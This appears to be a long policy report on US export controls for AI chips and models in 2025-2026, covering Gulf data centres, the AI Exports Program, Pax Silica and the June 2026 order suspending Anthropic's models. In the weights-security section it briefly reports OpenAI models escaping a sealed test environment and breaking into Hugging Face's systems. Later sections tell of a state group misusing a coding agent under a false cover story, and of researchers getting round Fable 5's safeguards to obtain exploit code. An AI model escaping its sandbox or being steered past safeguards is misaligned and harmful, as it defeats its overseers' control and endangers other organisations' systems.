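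US law still applies to an American chip in Abu Dhabi, but American police and courts have no power to seize it there. An Emirati government that fell out with Washington could take over the data centres or refuse entry to inspectors. The chips would lose value over several years without replacements and support, but until then the UAE would have computing power that few countries can match. The United States also could not recall model weights once someone had copied them from a server abroad.

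Other criticism concerns the president's family. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. In 2025 MGX, whose chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun, used World Liberty's digital dollar for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. The issuer can earn interest on the money backing the coin. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that the deal had overlapped with the chip negotiations, but found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one for the other. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun had agreed, shortly before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

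The chip agreement can also be explained as a continuation of earlier policy, since the Biden administration had already backed Microsoft's investment in G42 and strengthened military ties with the UAE. But BIS promised favourable treatment to MGX, the fund at the centre of the allegations, without saying why. A published reason would have made it easier to judge whether the promise served American security.

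### Strikes on data centres during the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In March Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that organisations in the region with links to 18 American technology companies, including Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft, were legitimate targets, as the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked.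 In October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities could become targets if the fighting resumed.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them said the 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase was to continue at its original site with better protection against air attack. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included interceptors and jamming equipment. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42 said work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the details under review.

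Spreading out the data centres would reduce what Iran could destroy in one attack, but each site would need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Large training runs also work best when the chips are close together, whereas many smaller groups of chips can share the work of answering users' questions. A dispersed network may therefore suit a regional AI service better than it suits OpenAI's largest training runs. It would also give G42 and American inspectors more sites to guard and check for missing chips.

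The security conditions on American chips mainly guard against theft and misuse, but air strikes can destroy computing power that American companies and the Emirati government rely on. The war has weakened the argument that the Gulf is a safe and quick alternative to building in the United States, but it has not stopped construction. A Gulf executive said that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that state-backed Emirati companies kept building after taking steps to protect their workers.

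### How much is running in late 2026

Public reports do not show that any part of Stargate UAE was operating by early November 2026. The partners had planned to open the first 200 megawatts that year, or 4% of the intended 5 gigawatts. El Colombiano described this portion as nearly finished, while The National wrote on 27 October that its progress was unclear. The National also described everything beyond the 1-gigawatt first phase as existing only on paper.

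The UAE's other data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which implies an average load of about 340 megawatts, but that includes ordinary computing as well as AI. Microsoft's Biden-era chips are the clearest public evidence of American AI hardware already in the country, and by TPP they equal fewer than 7,000 H100s.

Saudi Arabia's figures are also mostly plans. Humain wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, but in September it was still seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The 35,000 GB300 chips covered by its licence would use about 70 megawatts, roughly 1% of that target.

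## Export promotion and AI data centres in other partner countries

BIS counts Norway, Japan and Britain as close partners, so the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement for American chips, and buyers there do not have to negotiate for them as the Emiratis did. The controls on Chinese-owned companies and forbidden uses still apply. Since July 2025, American policy towards such countries has mostly aimed to increase sales. The government has created an export programme, signed a declaration with 25 partners and made separate technology agreements with several of them. These measures create very few obligations concerning chips.

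### The American AI Exports Program

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for packages of American hardware, models and software that allies could buy whole. It also asked allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell China what American companies could not. If they refused, it suggested tariffs and the foreign direct product rule as ways to press them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 the same day, which told the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. (Its official name is now the American SI Exports Program.)

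The department's International Trade Administration, which promotes exports, runs the programme. In a Federal Register notice (2026), it invited consortia of companies to propose "full-stack" packages between April and June 2026. Each package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud infrastructure, data processing, AI models, security, and applications for a field such as health care or farming. An American company must lead the consortium. The consortium does not need a buyer when it applies, but it must name its target countries and the foreign competition there.

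The strictest terms concern China. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or have majority owners from one. A package cannot include an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, even if an American company runs it. The terms for hardware are looser. The consortium only has to disclose Chinese equipment suppliers that are not members, subcontractors or local partners. The department presumes that the hardware qualifies if at least 51% of its value comes from American manufacturing. This threshold could be hard to reach with chips made in Taiwan, but the department can approve a package that falls short.

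Foreign companies may join a consortium. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may provide the main hardware or the AI model, but only for its home country. A French developer's closed model could therefore be the AI model in a package for France, but not in one for Poland.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department approved 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Salesforce, the business-software company, leads one of them. Its package combines its cloud, its own and other companies' models, and software agents, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*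 (2026). A foreign government could buy this package as a service without importing any chips. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for a particular deal without offering all five layers.

Approved consortia can get introductions to foreign governments, referrals to federal lenders and faster review of their export licences. The notice guarantees none of these benefits and states that approval does not guarantee a licence. The conditions apply only to sellers, so a buyer does not have to remove Huawei equipment or turn away Chinese customers unless an export licence or another BIS rule requires it.

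The main argument for the programme is that China already sells such packages. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "AI in a box" products from Alibaba and Huawei that combine Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-trained models for countries with less technical expertise. Chinese competition is most plausible for small orders, because Huawei cannot equip a gigawatt campus abroad but could spare the few hundred chips that one of these packages might need.

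Critics fear that the government will spend its effort on sales that would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to treat the programme as economic statecraft. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, which gives the critics' worry some support. The notice favours proposals for markets where American help could decide a choice between American and Chinese technology, but it allows any market, does not rank proposals and sets no limit on approvals. A fair test would be whether the consortia win contracts that Huawei or Alibaba would otherwise have won, and it is too early to know.

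### Pax Silica

The State Department leads a separate initiative called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and a separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35 (ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026)). Paraguay became the declaration's 26th signatory in October (ABC Color's *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia”* (2026)). Other signatories include Germany, India, the Netherlands, Norway, Qatar, the UAE and the European Union, for which the Commission signed in June (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's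 chips, is not a signatory.

Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) describes the declaration as nonbinding. Its signatories "will endeavour" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, according to the text quoted by the Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology. The declaration does not promise a specific number of chips or set a security standard for data centres.

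Ten of the participants signed a second declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They want to protect sensitive technologies, including materials, parts and know-how whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage, and critical infrastructure, including ports and the networks that manage shipping. They plan working groups on five subjects, including supply chains and security. The declaration does not name China. The Netherlands, one of the most important partners because of its control over ASML, did not sign.

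Signing Pax Silica declarations does not change how BIS treats a country. Singapore was a founder and signed again on 15 November. Reports emerged the next day of BIS's rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, as ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* noted. Qatar signed both declarations and still needed a separate deal for its chips.

The money behind Pax Silica is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it planned to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had provided or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids of up to $50 million for a system that would verify cargo and use AI to flag risky shipments, starting in Panama. The system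 might help find diverted chips. No winner was public by mid-November. The initiative's biggest project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in New Clark City, north of Manila.

### Agreements with single countries

Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea signed similar ones the next month. All three are memoranda of understanding, which record plans and create no legal duties. They cover joint work on AI, quantum computing and other fields, including AI exports and the protection of sensitive technology. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the British deal because of unrelated trade disputes. British buyers could still import chips, because they had never needed the deal to do so.

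In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States said they would greatly increase trade in AI processors and other data-centre equipment, and India joined Pax Silica that month. Indian buyers benefit more from India's place in A:5, the group of close partners to which BIS added it in 2018, than from either document. The Diffusion Framework would have overridden that status by placing India in the middle tier.

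The Qatari agreement, announced on 23 November 2026, is much more specific. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state AI company, and 200,000 for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The agreement has rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement does not name a chip model, so the computing power Qatar can import depends on what it orders and when. If all 300,000 were GB300s, they would have the computing power of about a million H100s, and newer chips would provide more.

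| Instrument | Legal form | Chips | Security | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exports Program | Government programme with conditions for sellers | Faster licence review, no promise of approval | Sellers must describe their measures | Barred as members, subcontractors and local partners; some hardware only disclosed |
| Pax Silica declarations | Statements of intent | An "endeavour" to give access | Planned cooperation | Not named |
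| Technology Prosperity Deals | Non-binding memoranda | No amounts | Planned cooperation | No ban |
| Qatar agreement | Government deal, carried out through export authorisations | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Access rules and customer checks | Not mentioned in the announcement |

### The draft that would have made such deals a rule

Early in 2026 BIS considered making government agreements a standard requirement for the largest exports. The draft it withdrew that March would have required inspections for orders of more than 1,000 GB300s. For clusters of 200,000 or more, it would probably have required a government agreement and investment in American AI infrastructure. A cluster of 200,000 needs about 400 megawatts, so Stargate UAE would have passed that threshold at its full 1 gigawatt but not with its first 200 megawatts. Qatar's chips would have passed it too if they all went into one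 cluster.

A general rule of this kind would also have affected close allies. Stargate Norway, with 100,000 planned chips, would have been large enough to be subject to inspections. Governments that had objected to their place in the Diffusion Framework would have had reason to object again.

The idea of trading chips for investment outlived the draft. The Commerce Department linked the Qatari agreement to a 2025 economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion", including investment in the United States, and the Emirati licences reportedly came with similar expectations. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the framework as an attempt to balance control over technology, the promotion of American products and leverage for deals between countries. Individual deals preserve that leverage because Washington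 can ask each government for something different, but a country planning a large data centre cannot look up what it would have to offer.

### Three projects

Company announcements are the main evidence for data centres in allied countries, and several plans have changed since the companies made them.

| Project | Owner | Planned size | Intended customer | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
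| Stargate Norway, near Narvik | Joint venture of Aker and Nscale | 230 megawatts; 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 | OpenAI | Microsoft reported in April 2026 to be renting capacity meant for OpenAI |
| Stargate UK, partly in north-east England | Nscale | Up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first, possibly 31,000 later | OpenAI | Paused by OpenAI in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's data-centre agreement with Tata, India | HyperVault, a Tata company | 100 megawatts at first, possibly 1 gigawatt later | OpenAI | Agreement announced in February 2026 |

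Aker is a Norwegian industrial investor, and Nscale is a British company that builds data centres and rents out the chips in them. They chose Narvik for its cheap hydroelectric power and cool climate, and planned to add another 290 megawatts later. OpenAI announced the project in July 2025 as its first Stargate site in Europe and said Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Microsoft, which already had a large contract at Narvik, would take capacity meant for OpenAI.

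The 100,000 chips planned for the Norwegian site are almost three times as many as the United States licensed for G42 in November 2025. The site's location does not trigger a licence requirement, and the United States has published no security conditions for it. Norwegian law and European data-protection rules apply to the site. The EAR still apply to the chips, including the limits on resale and on renting to Chinese companies.

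OpenAI presented Stargate UK as a way to run its models in Britain for customers that care about jurisdiction, such as public services and finance. In April 2026 it paused the project and blamed energy costs and regulation. An exemption from export controls could not make the project economic. The pause also shows that a host country can quickly lose its main tenant.

The Indian agreement makes OpenAI the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services. One purpose is to let Indian customers keep their data in the country. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the first 100 megawatts would be enough for about 50,000 GB300s, though the partners did not announce how many chips they would use or which model. The site would be subject to India's data laws, and its American chips would also be subject to the EAR.

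### What hosts gain and what they risk

A data centre brings construction work, some tax revenue and faster service, and lets a country keep sensitive data within its borders, but it employs few people once it is running. Its electricity use is a drawback even where power is plentiful. If it ran constantly at its full planned 520 megawatts, the Narvik site would use about 4.6 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 3% of what Norway generates.

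A local data centre also gives a government less independence than it seems to. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The host country depends on American suppliers for newer chips and on American developers for the best closed models.

In June 2026 foreign users suddenly lost access to Anthropic's newest models under a US government order. Lawfare reports that access returned after 18 days. At a Pax Silica meeting in Washington the same month, the United States announced new initiatives to expand the project, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

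Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries cannot afford to train leading models, but can control how and where they run them. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on local hardware and keep open-weight models in reserve. The last two recommendations conflict with the American packages. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the export programme excludes them. A country that buys a package can still run a Chinese model on other equipment, but it has to pay for two systems and may irritate the US government.

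### Does spreading computing power make the United States safer?

The United States gains sales, foreign customers accustomed to its software, and access to electricity abroad while American projects wait for grid connections. Supporters add that computing power in Norway or Japan strengthens countries that would probably side with the United States in a conflict. Spreading out the sites also prevents one attack or power failure from disabling them all. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres have made that risk more concrete.

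But each additional site gives thieves another place to steal chips. It can also expose model weights, because a company that serves a closed model from a foreign data centre has to store the weights there. As in the Gulf, American leverage also shrinks once the host has its chips. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supports exports but also calls for "rigorous and consistent security rules" to keep chips and cloud computing from being diverted to adversaries.

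The seriousness of these risks depends on the host country. Norway and Britain are NATO members with long records of sharing intelligence and enforcing sanctions with the United States, and their courts would probably help to recover stolen equipment. Exporting chips to them looks safer than exporting to a state that also has close ties to China. Customers in allied countries still need checking, because a Norwegian data centre that rented chips to a Chinese laboratory through an intermediary would undermine the controls as effectively as a Malaysian one.

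The comparison also depends on what would happen without American exports. If Huawei would otherwise supply the country, the American sale keeps a Chinese company out of its networks. But Huawei could not realistically supply a 230-megawatt site in Norway at its present output. If the US withheld its chips, the data centre would probably go unbuilt or American companies would use the chips elsewhere. The case for such exports therefore rests mainly on the ally's value as a host rather than on keeping Huawei out.

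### How trusted status is earned and lost

The most useful form of trust a country can gain is a move to a better BIS country group, which India received in 2018 and the UAE in 2026. In both cases Washington cited the country's export controls and its defence relationship with the United States. BIS can also trust individual companies, by approving a data centre in advance or putting its owner on a list like the Emirati one, and a buyer with an American parent company may be exempt from some licence requirements. The export programme gives a consortium priority for licences but does not give its foreign customer trusted status with BIS.

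A country can lose its status more easily than it can gain it, because BIS can change a country's treatment by rule and take comments afterwards. A government's own conduct may not be enough to keep that status. In Singapore's case, BIS's stated reason for the November licence requirement was an unacceptable risk of diversion, which depends partly on what companies in the country do. A company can also lose an approval if it breaks the conditions, or if Washington changes its policy on the whole category, as happened to the owners of foreign chip plants in China in 2025.

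Lawfare attributes such reversals to the rising cost of controls, which now fall on the American companies whose technological lead the government wants to protect. In this view, officials tighten the rules for security reasons and loosen them when the companies' losses become politically difficult. If so, trusted partners can expect their status to change again, whatever they do. A government could partly protect itself by asking for written terms on notice of changes, existing equipment and repairs before it commits land and electricity to American chips. The Pax Silica declarations contain no such terms.

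## Controls on AI models and their weights, 2025 to 2026

A data centre in Narvik or Abu Dhabi needs American chips, but most foreign users of American AI don't import any hardware. They send prompts over the internet to a model in someone else's data centre. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut many of them off too by ordering Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop providing its two newest models to foreigners without a licence. No published rule required this. The only export classification that BIS wrote for AI models covered their weights, and BIS never enforced it.

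### The weights rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Framework's classification 4E091 required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced private models to any country. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's ability, according to Perkins Coie, and set the limit at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the proxy was rough, since xAI's Grok 4 would have been over the limit and OpenAI's GPT-5, a stronger model, under it.

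The rule exempted open-weight models, since anyone can already download them. A developer could have tried to use this exemption for an open model it had trained further in private. BIS therefore controlled such private versions if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the model's total training operations, whichever was higher. For example, if an open model had taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could have added 3 × 10^25 and stayed exempt, because 25% of the new total is 4.5 × 10^25. If it had added 6 × 10^25, it would have needed a licence to export the weights, because the threshold would have been 5.25 × 10^25.

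Private models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The control would have loosened each time someone published a better open model. If open models trail private ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, many private models would have become exempt within months of release.

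Companies from the United States and its 18 closest partners could send controlled weights abroad without a licence, except to China and the other arms-embargoed countries, if the data centre that stored them met the framework's security conditions. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications from all other companies. A matching foreign direct product rule covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips, so a private French model trained in Paris on Nvidia hardware could have come under US law.

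When BIS stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025, it was unclear whether 4E091 would survive. The government's regulatory agenda listed only a plan for BIS to rescind "portions" of the framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News. The November 2026 rule deleted the classification, its foreign direct product rule and the licence exception for partner companies, as Holland & Knight report. The firm's summary of the rule mentions no new control on weights.

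### Why weights are harder to control than chips

The owner of an AI model may never notice that its weights have been stolen, because copying them leaves the original in place. Stealing chips requires moving hardware, and the owner can count what is left. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a private model of that size would fit on a single large storage drive and take about 37 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

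A thief would still need chips to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That is a tiny share of the chips China already has. Chip controls therefore limit how many people a stolen model could serve, but would not keep an intelligence agency from using it.

The United States has tried to control software before. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition, but by 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions because the methods had spread through academic papers and open-source programs. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that export controls work poorly on anything people can copy for almost nothing. This applies better to open-weight models than to private ones, because nobody can reconstruct a private model's weights from a published paper. Controlling private weights depends on keeping the file secret.

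### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
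| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND's first recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them and prepare for disloyal employees. Stopping the most capable state agencies would require further measures, such as hardware that protects the weights while the model is running, physical limits on outgoing data and networks cut off from the internet. The Diffusion Framework's conditions for foreign data centres included a limit on outgoing data, but those conditions ended with the framework.

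The same security levels apply at home and abroad, but the operator of a foreign site cannot remove the risk posed by the host government. That government controls the police, the power supply and the building permits, and it can compel local staff to cooperate. A company that wanted level 5 protection in Abu Dhabi would have to treat the Emirati state as a possible attacker, which is difficult when that state's companies built the site.

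Leading developers are probably at about level 3. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the measures should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but it excluded the most sophisticated state-backed teams and insiders. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment that the company believed was sealed and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which suggests that isolation is still hard to achieve. The incident was not a theft of weights, but level 4 depends on the kind of isolation that failed. Outsiders cannot properly check how secure developers are, because developers publish their security goals in more detail than their test results.

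### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cyber security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June.

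The letter required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide" or released it to any "foreign person", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, the kind of single-company notice that BIS had used for Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds:

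- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The legal definition of a foreign person includes companies incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office was therefore a foreign person, and letting her use the model counted as a "deemed export" to Canada. An American living in Paris was not a foreign person, but the ban on sending the models to any destination raised doubts about whether he could use them.

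The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

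### Trusted partners and the end of the order

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. It also reports that US officials had worried about an earlier Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. As far as public accounts show, the annex included no foreign governments. The letter did not remove the licence requirement for Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the requirements later, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

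He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At the same time, and perhaps in exchange, Anthropic made several promises, described in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, report serious ways around its safeguards and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter would also block more harmless requests.

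Informal control continued after the legal restriction ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence for any of them. OpenAI had already accepted a similar arrangement. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

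### Is using a model an export?

The 2025 weights rule was still legally in force in June 2026, but it would not have achieved the department's aim because it covered copies of the weights, which Fable 5's ordinary users never receive.

| | Classification 4E091 | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Private models above 10^26 operations, with exceptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by name |
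| What needed a licence | Sending the weights | Sending the models or letting foreigners use them |
| Companies in allied countries | Exempt under security conditions | No exemption at first |
| Foreign employees | Permanent staff of US and partner companies exempt | Licence needed, until 26 June for Mythos 5 |
| Form | Published regulation, open to comment | Private letter |
| In effect | January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced | 12 to 30 June 2026 |

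BIS had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter does not fit the regulations for similar reasons. A deemed export is a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer without seeing the weights.

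The department could reply that answers leak the technology, because a rival can train its own model on them by distillation. But under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. Harvard Law Review regards distillation as a similar case. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That would support restrictions on particular answers, but the letter covered both models in full. Rozenshtein still found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

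The worldwide scope is harder to defend, because the military-intelligence provision covers named countries and the letter applied the same restrictions to a Danish hospital as to a Chinese spy agency. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later.

### The government's security case

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. That fear had a basis, since Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group needed only accounts and a false story about defensive testing, which supports the claim that using a model remotely can be as dangerous as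 stealing a copy. The evidence comes from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified how well the campaign succeeded.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. It says that weaker ones, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the government published no evaluation contradicting it. Over 80 cyber-security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

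Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order came from the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Earlier in 2026 the government had put Anthropic on a national-security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute makes it harder to rule out a political motive, though OpenAI's similar restrictions suggest that officials were worried about more than one company.

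The spread of open-weight models weakens the case for the order against Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests are right, a free download would give foreign hackers anything they lost when the model was withdrawn. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

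The case for restricting Mythos 5 is stronger. Open-weight models still trail the leading American ones at hacking, as the July tests of Kimi K3 showed, so restricting a model like Mythos 5 probably gives defenders several months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something comparable. This argument supports a list of trusted defenders, which the department produced after two weeks. A list limited to American institutions still helps people abroad when Microsoft or Google fixes a widely used product, but it does not help a foreign power company check its own software.

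Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He presented the current framework as an executive order of 2 June, which lets developers volunteer models for government testing up to 30 days before release. But if BIS can respond to a refusal with an "is informed" letter, testing is less voluntary than the order suggests. If BIS published a control with technical limits, developers would know in advance which models need a licence. Mayer Brown points out that BIS already has a temporary classification, 0Y521, for this kind of case.

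### Allied dependence and sovereign AI

European officials and other allies complained of their new dependence on decisions in Washington, Semafor reported. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, said the order had hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disagrees with Europeans who saw the order as a weapon aimed at them. It argues that the department used export control because no better tool was immediately available, and that foreigners were affected because export law is written around them. American users lost the models too. This is a fair account of the motive, but a European hospital would lose access whatever the motive.

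Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that foreign access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, without regard to alliances. Companies that used the models through large cloud providers lost access when everyone else did, so buying from a different cloud did not protect them. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that this is a single case. Users kept Anthropic's older models throughout, and for most of them the order meant going back to the previous version for 18 days. A longer order covering every model from several American developers would do far more damage, and the June letter is a precedent for such an order.

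Comparing AI to satellite navigation exaggerates what allies can do. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own Galileo system despite decades of alliance. But a satellite system works for years once it is in orbit, whereas a leading AI model is out of date within months. The cost of the final training run for leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, the centrepiece of a £2 billion programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

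A country can more easily afford to run models itself. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that secure hardware for government and critical services would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. But they also cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and in four out of five of those the partner is American.

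Falling back on open-weight models also carries political risk. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a defence of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their best work. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough hardware to run them, rather than rely on a hosting service that could close.

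Under the proposal, governments would negotiate access guarantees that include published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allied defenders. The June letters offered none of these, although two weeks of talks produced a list of trusted American institutions. The US government follows similar advice itself. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the order to Anthropic, the president told American national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

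## Smuggling, enforcement and checks on where chips are

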